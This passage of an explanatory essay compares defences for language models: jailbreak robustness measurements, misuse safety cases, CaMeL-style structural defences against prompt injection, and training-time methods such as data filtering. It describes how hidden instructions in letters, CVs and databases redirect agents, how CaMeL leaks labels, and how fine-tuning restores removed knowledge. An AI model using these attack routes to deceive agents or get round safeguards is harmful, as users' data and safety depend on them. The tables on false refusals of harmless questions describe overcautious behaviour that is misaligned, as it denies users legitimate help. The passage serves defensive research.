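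The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the ranking suggests. In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, attackers found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours. But 198,000 attempts would have produced only three or four high-risk attacks at the first generation's rate and about two at the cascade's, so finding one could easily be luck. The guarded model, questions and rewards also differed between tests.

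No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### How long experts need

The most useful independent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release. Its red team records how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the team had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. For biological misuse, finding one took 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

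The increase of about 40 times in the time needed is good evidence that some systems had become harder to attack, but part of it arose because the team broke the earlier system with a published technique and had to invent a new one for the later system. The team members were also experts, and a beginner would probably need much longer to invent the same attack.

Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, calls time a "pretty rough metric" and gives examples of how much it varies:

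| Comparison | Less protected case | Better protected case |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, other harmful requests and biological ones | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Davies attributes most of the improvement to developers' spending on safeguards, not to more capable models. The institute's data support him, since differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness in a public contest to attack AI agents. A developer therefore cannot expect the next model to be safer without extra work, and strong protection against biological weapons misuse is weak evidence that the same model is protected against cybercrime.

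The newest figures are from 2026, when the institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder also reports that the institute could not confirm that OpenAI's final fix worked.

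The later GPT-5.6 seems to have had similar weaknesses before its release. Penligent, a security company, reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some of which took only hours to develop. These attacks apparently left the model's hacking ability intact, unlike the disguises that lowered Claude's science scores. OpenAI says it blocked the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

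Effort can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at costs up to an estimated $14,000, though a skilled person using other methods might do better. At $520 an hour, the rate Anthropic uses to describe its top bounty, the six hours spent on GPT-5.5 would cost about $3,100.

Automation could make the time experts need to find an attack a poor measure of how hard the attack is. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute said it had developed an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

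All of these figures also measure the effort needed to find a jailbreak, and only the first attacker has to find it. If that person publishes the jailbreak, others can use it within minutes. The developer then needs to notice and fix the weakness before someone uses it to do serious harm.

The institute still sees value in defences that eventually fail. The cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so unprotected systems will probably match today's best models later. Strong safeguards on today's best models can delay dangerous uses and give governments and companies time to prepare, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer".

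### Turning attack cost into a safety case

Seven hours of expert work may be enough to protect against one kind of harm but far too little for another. To connect such a figure to the risk, some developers use a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the knowledge or skill to help with the harm. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer needs a control case, which relies on safeguards.

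*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for a hypothetical developer. The developer first sets a limit on the expected harm its model may add. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how long each tester spends evading the safeguards and how many answers the tester gets. The developer also runs a separate test to estimate how much time account bans would add for an attacker.

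The next step is to estimate how many people would accept these delays. For any version of the model, the expected yearly harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of serious attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the model and for one with the protected model. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

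Safeguards enter the calculation by delaying success:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number an attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time spent evading them. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 200 requests and would make ten a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If evasion takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. The safeguards prevent harm from anyone who gives up before then.

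A public universal jailbreak could reduce E(r) to almost nothing for everyone. Clymer and colleagues simulate this worst case. The risk rises gradually, because a serious attempt takes time even with an unprotected model. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit. The hypothetical developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it acts in time.

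Making attacks slow and difficult keeps the risk low while the safeguards work, and repairing the safeguards quickly limits the damage after they fail. Each can partly make up for weakness in the other. If a jailbreak is easy to find, the developer must repair it faster or start from a lower level of risk, and if repairs are slow, the safeguards must be harder to beat.

The numbers in the example are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month limit as arbitrary. Anthropic's estimated times for routine classifier adjustments fall within that limit, but its repairs of fundamental weaknesses might take longer. Reading prompts and answers together was a design change rather than a routine adjustment. If such a change took more than a month, the developer in the example would have to restrict access to the model, which would harm its customers.

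The developer must also learn about the jailbreak, and the one-month period in the example starts only when it identifies the danger. Clymer and colleagues suggest looking for jailbreaks through continuous red-teaming, rewards for reports and even purchases on black markets. Anthropic uses its bounty programme partly to check whether its monitoring detects attacks.

Much of the calculation also depends on expert judgement, because nobody has good data on how many people would try to build a weapon with a chatbot or how long they would persist. The example covers beginners with less than $30,000, so some of them could afford a jailbreak even at FAR.AI's figure of $14,000. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally more useful than having no model. It at least requires a developer to state how long its safeguards must hold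 and how quickly it can respond.

The argument works poorly for harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly. A weapons project may take months, but a prompt injection can make an agent leak private data within seconds. A fix the next day would protect other users but would not recover the data.

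## The case for restricting what a deceived model can do

Structural defences are meant to prevent such losses by limiting what a deceived model can do, without relying on it to recognise an attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

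Restricting what a deceived model can do is attractive because the protection doesn't depend on the attacker's wording. A new phrasing may get past a filter, but it can't make an agent email strangers if the agent has no means of doing so.

### Why a database is easier to protect

Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, as Adversa AI does. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that language models will get a similar fix.

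A database engine carries out instructions, but it only stores data or uses it in a query. Once the programmer has separated the two, the engine can never run a visitor's text as a command. A language model uses everything it reads to predict the next token. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's sentence both influence the prediction.

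David C therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an attacker tricks into misusing them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he doubts that anyone can fully fix it in a language model. He recommends safeguards outside the model that follow fixed rules. He also passes on a principle from an online discussion that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An agent reading emails from strangers would then have no access to privileged tools. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

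His prediction that prompt injection may never have a complete fix could be wrong, but the case for structural defences depends only on the weaker claim that attackers can still deceive today's models. The adaptive tests support that claim.

### Simple ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that keep untrusted text away from an agent's decisions to different degrees.

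| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Very little through outside text |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
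| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and a second model without tools reads untrusted text | Change what the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose, for example after turning it into a database query | Influence the steps before the deletion |

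The safest designs are also the most limited. An action selector could give a shop's customer a link to their last order, but it could not read a complaint and decide what to do about it. Restricting an agent to a few ordinary tools may not be enough to make it safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

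Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a quicker check. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in a single session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant that reads all incoming mail, searches the user's inbox and sends messages has all three properties, so a spam email could make it forward private messages to an attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data, or having a person approve messages to anyone the user does not already trust. Grok also had all three properties in Adversa AI's attack, because it read a stranger's page, held the user's conversation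 and could open web addresses.

The rule is easy to apply, but many useful agents need all three properties. Meta requires human approval or another reliable check in such cases. An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. For example, it could research on the open web, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it accesses internal systems. Meta does not claim that following the rule makes an agent safe in every respect. An injection could still put false information into its answer.

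### CaMeL, step by step

The best-known structural defence is CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the dual LLM design, which Willison had proposed in 2023. That design stops untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions, but an attacker can still change the information those actions use. CaMeL adds a way to track where each piece of information came from. It has four parts:

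- The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts information from it, but has no tools.
- The interpreter, an ordinary piece of software, runs the program and calls the tools. It labels each value with its origin and with who may read it, and passes these labels on to anything calculated from that value.
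- Security policies, also written in Python, check the labels before each tool call and decide whether to allow it.

Suppose a user tells an email assistant to send the March budget to the address in a supplier's letter. An attacker has altered the letter by adding a hidden instruction to forward the user's whole inbox and replacing the supplier's address with the attacker's own.

1. The planning model reads the request but not the letter. Its program opens the letter, has the quarantined model extract an email address, opens the budget and sends it to that address.
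2. The interpreter opens the letter and labels its text as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the letter. The hidden instruction may deceive it, but it has no tools and the program asks it only for an email address. It returns the attacker's address, which inherits the "untrusted" label.
4. The interpreter opens the budget and labels it as readable only by the company's staff.
5. Before the email goes out, the policy checks both labels. The recipient has no permission to read the budget, so the policy blocks the email or asks the user to confirm it.

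The hidden instruction fails because the program contains no step that forwards the inbox. Only the policy stops the attack that uses a false address. Without a policy, the assistant would send the budget to the attacker while following its plan exactly. The policy would also have blocked sending the budget to the supplier's real address, because the two addresses carry the same labels.

### What CaMeL guarantees

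In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define CaMeL's central guarantee, which they call control-flow integrity. The agent can act only within a plan that depends on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows, but it cannot add a new one.

The guarantee does not cover the information that passes through the plan, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment. Protecting that information depends on correctly written policies. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, adds that individually permitted flows of information may cause harm in combination. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so a user who pastes in a malicious prompt from a website gives the planning model the attacker's instructions.

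Even limits on an agent's actions depend on what its plan contains. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs without policies, the planning model wrote a loop that could call any of several tools as the file directed. An attacker who controlled the file could then choose the agent's actions.

Secrets can also leak through indirect signals. For example, if a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can see the site's access log can learn the number by counting the visits. Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak in how CaMeL labels values. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never labels the variable as secret,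 even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer text could remove the value's "untrusted" label. The second error seems more likely to matter in practice, because agents often build messages this way. Developers can correct such errors, but until they do, even a well-written policy may rely on the wrong label.

### What the tests found

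Peters-Gill and colleagues compared attacks with and without CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which a main agent delegates work to specialised agents. They used no security policies, so the results measure the effect of separating planning from reading. The table shows attack success rates over 949 cases per model.

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
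| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The benefit is clear for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks were too weak to show much about the other three models. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's score of zero without CaMeL does not mean it would resist an adaptive attack.

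AgentDojo also suits this kind of defence. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of user task and attack in its banking tests, the attack needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never include, such as a payment when the user had only asked for a summary of recent transactions. Similarly, He and colleagues left CaMeL out of their comparison of defences because a fair test needs tasks in which both the user's goal and the attack depend on untrusted information.

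Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL on the banking tests with its policies on and off, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. Each system attempted 16 tasks three times without attacks and then faced the attacks.

| System and model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
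| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

The policies stopped the few attacks that had got through, but they also cut completed tasks by nearly half. Banking may be unusually hard, because some of its tasks require the agent to pay a bill according to an untrusted file. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) says CaMeL's creators reported that it completed 67% of tasks across AgentDojo as a whole. Garby and colleagues had an interest in their own system doing well, they did not test an agent without any defence, and some of the CaMeL runs never finished. Still, the drop was so large for both models that chance probably doesn't explain it.

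### Newer designs

Some newer designs are meant to recover the lost tasks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which also labels information by its origin and secrecy. But its planning model chooses one action at a time, and the system hides a result from that model only if showing it would restrict what the agent could do next. A quarantined model can then give answers in a fixed format to narrow questions about the hidden text.

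With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. With the policy checks off, every agent that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, was open to practical attacks. The policies therefore look essential, although Peters-Gill and colleagues and several other teams have tested CaMeL-like designs without them.

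Randori makes exceptions differently. When it writes its plan, before reading any untrusted data, it can declare that it will trust a particular piece of information for a particular purpose. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 31 of 48 tasks with these exceptions and 26 without them. But both successful attacks on Randori exploited such an exception. The user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The labels showed only that the payment details came from the file the user had specified.

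Randori also comes with a computer-checked mathematical proof that its software tracks information correctly, and CaMeL has no comparable proof. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs. CaMeL itself checks each action against its policies only when the agent is about to take it.

### Several agents, or a whole screen

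CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked the main agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The main agent used one agent to retrieve the details from a database and another to send messages, and all three used CaMeL. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The main agent's planning model never received it, but the main agent put the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

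Every successful attack on CaMeL in the table of five models worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by giving agents two separate channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot see. No attack in their tests succeeded after this change. One of CaMeL's creators, Ilia Shumailov, worked on this study, so a test of the new design by an unconnected team using adaptive attacks would be useful.

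Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. They normally look at the screen after every click to decide what to do next, but a planning model that looked at the screen could read an attacker's instructions. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planning model write a plan in advance that covers many possible screens. A second model then looks at the screen to answer questions from the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five tool calls for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo.

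An attacker cannot add a step to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can make the agent click through to a malicious website. Policies offer little protection, because a click at a given point on the screen could log the user in, delete a file or open the attacker's page. A second model can check the first model's description of the screen, but this again has the problem of relying on models to recognise deception.

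Adding only part of CaMeL to an existing agent may achieve little. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version that derived fixed rules from the user's request and checked the agent's commands to the computer against them. This version kept the ordinary agent instead of separating planning from reading. It produced no measurable improvement in security across five models, each tested on 200 combinations of task and attack. The paper does not extend this result to CaMeL itself.

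### The cost in usefulness

Critics object that many people want agents because agents can deal with the unexpected. If a user asks an agent to complete today's to-do list, the agent has to read the list before it can choose its tools. A fixed plan can also go wrong when an agent gets incomplete information. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents receive data for the wrong dates and carry on, because the agents' plans didn't include a check of the dates.

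On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Supporters can reasonably hope that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning, though two models are weak evidence of a trend. The loss is much larger for screen-based agents, where Foerster and colleagues' system kept at most 57% of the performance of ordinary agents built on leading models.

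CaMeL also makes extra calls to a language model, which slow it down. Tallam and Miller estimate that processing ten emails could take more than ten seconds, based on the speed of GPT-4. Companies could reduce the delay by reusing plans for common requests and extracting simple information with ordinary software.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that developers should build agents for particular jobs instead of trying to protect an agent that can do anything. They argue that an email and calendar assistant would lose little by planning ahead, because a stranger's email should rarely decide what the assistant does next. The argument is convincing for routine office work, but less so for an agent that must investigate a problem and respond to what it finds.

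### Writing policies and approving exceptions

Somebody has to decide which information each tool may use, and a large organisation may have hundreds of tools. Tallam and Miller, who work at the security company SentinelAI, expect the resulting rules to become inconsistent and hard to check. They suggest rules that many tools can share, such as one that keeps files within the company. This would reduce the work, but people would still have to label the information correctly and decide who may see it. The rules would also have to be strict enough to stop attacks without blocking the supplier's real address.

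Many designs leave difficult cases to the user. But people who see too many warnings start to approve requests without reading them, and an attacker may word a request to look routine. Even a careful user could miss private data hidden in an email as invisible characters. Checking a message is harder still when the assistant reads it aloud.

Tallam and Miller therefore propose asking for approval less often. Their system would allow low-risk actions such as listing calendar events, ask for a quick confirmation before moving a file, and require stronger approval for a bank transfer or an outside email. Labels could also make each question more useful. In the budget example, the assistant could use them to tell the user that the address came from the supplier's letter and that the budget is confidential. The user would then have a specific reason to check the address, although some users still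 won't check it.

Companies must also decide what an agent may do with the accounts it uses. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) points out that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is permitted to do there. OpenAI advises security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for and to keep its work within set limits.

### When the user wants the harmful text

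Structural defences do almost nothing against jailbreaks. They protect a user's task from somebody else's instructions, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and the harm may lie in the answer itself. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a weapon, for example, there may be no email or tool for the defence to block.

Supporters can answer that harmful actions and harmful text need different solutions. A bank's assistant should not send money to a thief even if its model will write anything a user asks for, and removing the assistant's payment tool would not stop the model from explaining how to make a poison. Preventing that explanation depends on filters around the model or on training the model to refuse.

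## The case for changing what the model knows and how it is trained

Filters and structural defences work only where the developer or operator runs them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, can also undo its safety training. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the most advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones. Supporters of changing the model itself conclude that lasting protection has to be built into its parameters, because no other defence comes with a published copy.

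Rathi and Radford (2026) make a similar argument about closed models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Refusal training and filters only make the capability harder to reach, which leaves developers and attackers in a "perpetual cat-and-mouse game".

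### Adversarial training

The oldest method trains a model on the inputs that currently do it the most harm. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, and its standard formula is

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

- x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is the correct answer.
- δ is the attacker's change to the input, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make.
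- f_θ is the model with parameters θ, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.
- The inner maximum is the attacker's move, which is to find the permitted change that raises the loss most.
- E is the average over the training examples, and the outer minimum is the developer's move, which is to adjust θ until this worst-case loss is as small as possible.

For pictures, Δ is easy to define. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, tested classifiers of small photographs with a Δ that let every colour value change by up to 8 steps out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. Software can search for the most harmful change by repeatedly taking small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest. This only approximates the true maximum, and the extra steps slow training. Giving robustness more weight also made Robey's classifiers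 less accurate on ordinary pictures, though more accurate on altered ones.

Adversarial training is harder for language than for images. A limit such as 8/255 per pixel has no equivalent for words, and nobody can write down Δ, the set of allowed changes, because an attacker may translate a request, put it into verse or spread it over ten messages. OpenAI and DARWIN therefore use an attacker model to approximate the inner maximum.

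### Training on internal states

Developers can also apply the changes to the model's activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer while it processes a text. Activations vary smoothly, like the colours of a picture, so software can search them in the same way. Many differently worded jailbreaks may produce similar activations, in which case developers would not need to predict the wording.

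Circuit Breakers (Zou et al., 2024) uses activations in this way. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), which compares Circuit Breakers with its own method, explains that it trains small sets of added parameters at several layers. The training aims to leave activations unchanged on harmless text and to turn them at right angles to their original direction on harmful text, which scrambles the model's processing of the harmful text. Adaptive attacks later broke Circuit Breakers.

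Latent adversarial training is closer to the formula above. Here δ is a change to the activations that pushes the model towards unwanted behaviour, and the model learns to behave well despite it.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a newer method that trains on simulated jailbreaks and needs no examples of real ones. The method is a form of steering, a defence that adjusts the model's activations towards refusal while it is running. The paper first shows why examples are a weak basis for steering. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained an existing method, AlphaSteer, on one family of jailbreaks, and the model's answers to the five unseen families still averaged 32% on a harmfulness scale from 0% to 100%. Training on two families left the average for the others at 29%, and training on three left it at 30%.

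Their own method alternates between two steps:

1. The inner step starts from the activations h_r of a model that is refusing a plain harmful request. It searches for directions v that, when added with strength R, have a large and consistent effect on later layers. Many of these directions make the model comply. The search favours simulated states, h_r + R × v, that the current defence finds hard to correct.
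2. The outer step trains a small network f, which gives every state a score. Refusing states should score higher than all others, and f should rise steeply around the simulated jailbroken states but stay flat around harmless ones.

When somebody uses the model, the defence moves each state h uphill several times:

h ← h + η × ∇f(h)

Here ∇f(h) is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The gradient is large at a jailbroken state, which therefore moves towards refusal, while a harmless state should hardly move because the gradient there is close to zero.

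The next table gives the average harmfulness score under six kinds of jailbreak, and the share of harmless but borderline questions that the model refused.

| Defence | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, false refusals | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Mistral 7B, false refusals | Qwen 2.5 7B, harmfulness | Qwen 2.5 7B, false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 7.4% | 59.7% | 1.7% | 33.3% | 4.6% |
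| Circuit Breakers | 3.9% | 49.0% | 5.4% | 83.3% | 5.7% | 35.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.1% | 38.4% | 6.7% | 32.3% | 5.8% | 28.3% |
| Simulated jailbreaks | 4.0% | 16.6% | 5.3% | 20.7% | 4.5% | 23.3% |

The new method stopped about as many jailbreaks as Circuit Breakers and caused far fewer false refusals. It still refused many more harmless questions than the undefended models did. The comparison may also make the method look better than it is, because some of its training prompts came from the same collection as the borderline questions.

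Chen, Wang and colleagues also let an attacker optimise against the defended Mistral model. This raised the harmfulness score for GCG, which searches for nonsense strings, from 7.1% to 12.6%, and to 15.5% when the attacker could also see f. The undefended model had scored 63%. The result is respectable, but a search for readable attacks or a contest among human attackers would be a harder test.

The method has a more basic limit for open-weight models. The network f runs beside the model, so anyone with a copy can switch f off. The model's parameters still contain whatever it knew before.

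### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model cannot reveal what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this idea by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without texts about dangerous biology. Their filter has two stages:

1. Software checks every document against a list of terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. More than 90% pass at this point, which keeps the process cheap.
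2. A small classifier reads the rest and discards the documents it judges to be about the unwanted subject.

The stricter of the two main versions did not use the classifier and discarded every document the list caught, which was 8.4% of those in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage. The milder version used the classifier only in the final stage, where it discarded 5% of the documents.

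O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. A model can score 46% without that knowledge by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never shows the model the options side by side, on which the filtered models did no better than chance.

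Filtering the data did not reduce general ability in the researchers' tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project, reports that the researchers were surprised that removing about a tenth of the data did so little harm. They came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

The filtered models also resisted tampering far better than models with other defences. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Even without an attacker, further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid Circuit Breakers, but it had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

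Filtering training data fails when somebody gives the model the missing information. The group had a language model write 1,000 questions, each of which a layperson could answer easily after reading the summary of a particular biology paper but would struggle to answer without it. Filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also gave it the summary.

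O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document could simply read it, so the model adds little. That is fair for a single fact but less convincing when an able model could explain and combine dozens of papers for a beginner. On a closed service, the same weakness can be useful, because the developer could let only trusted researchers connect the model to a library of sensitive papers.

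Filtering also suits facts better than behaviour. Other teams had removed toxic text from the training data and sometimes ended up with models that were easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to insult people or go along with harmful requests, whereas a particular scientific fact comes from a small number of documents. They also tried teaching the model false biology, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

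### Later tests of filtering

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They report a 33% reduction in harmful capability. The score on the test questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model knew little without filtering, and filtering removed a third of that. The experiment also showed how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. One classifier had done best on artificial test documents, but when the team added it as a second check on real training data, the model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than a model trained with no filter.

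To filter more precisely, Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens rather than whole documents. An article about indoor farming may mention food poisoning in one sentence, and a document filter must either discard the article or keep the sentence. In one version of their method, the model received the unwanted tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

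The effect of filtering grew with model size. Replacing tokens left the largest model no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

Developers had worried that a model without dangerous knowledge might fail to recognise what it should refuse. In this experiment, after both models were trained to refuse medical questions, the model with placeholders refused about twice as many as the unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford think the model only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Consistent with this, filtered models struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily set different rules for different forbidden subjects.

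Their fine-tuning test showed a smaller advantage for document filtering than *Deep Ignorance* did. Attackers needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to restore the knowledge in a model trained on filtered documents as in a model whose knowledge was suppressed after training. Replacing tokens instead of filtering documents raised this to 13 times. The two studies used different subjects, models and comparison defences, so the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found may not hold in general.

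The newest test concerns protein models, which biologists use to predict how a mutation will change a protein. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) compares models of up to 3 billion parameters trained with and without proteins from viruses. Increasing the size of models trained without viral proteins improved their predictions for viral mutations only 36% as much as it did for models trained with them, but 99% as much for other proteins.

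Fine-tuning on the missing proteins brought the largest model back to the level of the unfiltered model on its main task for between $47 and $79. Maiwald and colleagues also recalculated the cost of the attack in *Deep Ignorance* as about $50, assuming that the attacker already has suitable text.

Developers already filter training data. Maiwald and colleagues name the makers of the language models Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose training data excluded many viral genomes or proteins. It is hard to judge how well filtering works in commercial language models, because none of the developers whose statements O'Brien and colleagues surveyed in 2025 gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

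### Storing knowledge where it can be cut out

Filters miss some dangerous documents, and the model learns from them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that trains the model on dangerous text but lets that text change only a reserved group of parameters, which the developer later deletes. Dangerous documents that nobody had labelled also changed mostly the reserved parameters, apparently because those parameters already handled the subject. In a test on removing biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed more of it than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge.

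*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects. Each subject gets its own module, and a single pretraining run produces a model that the developer can offer with any combination of modules. The developer could give a vaccine laboratory the virology module and leave it out of the public version. The method worked on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and separated subjects better in the larger ones. An open-weight developer could publish the model without the sensitive modules, though attackers would then have a reason to steal the complete version.

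### Removing knowledge after training

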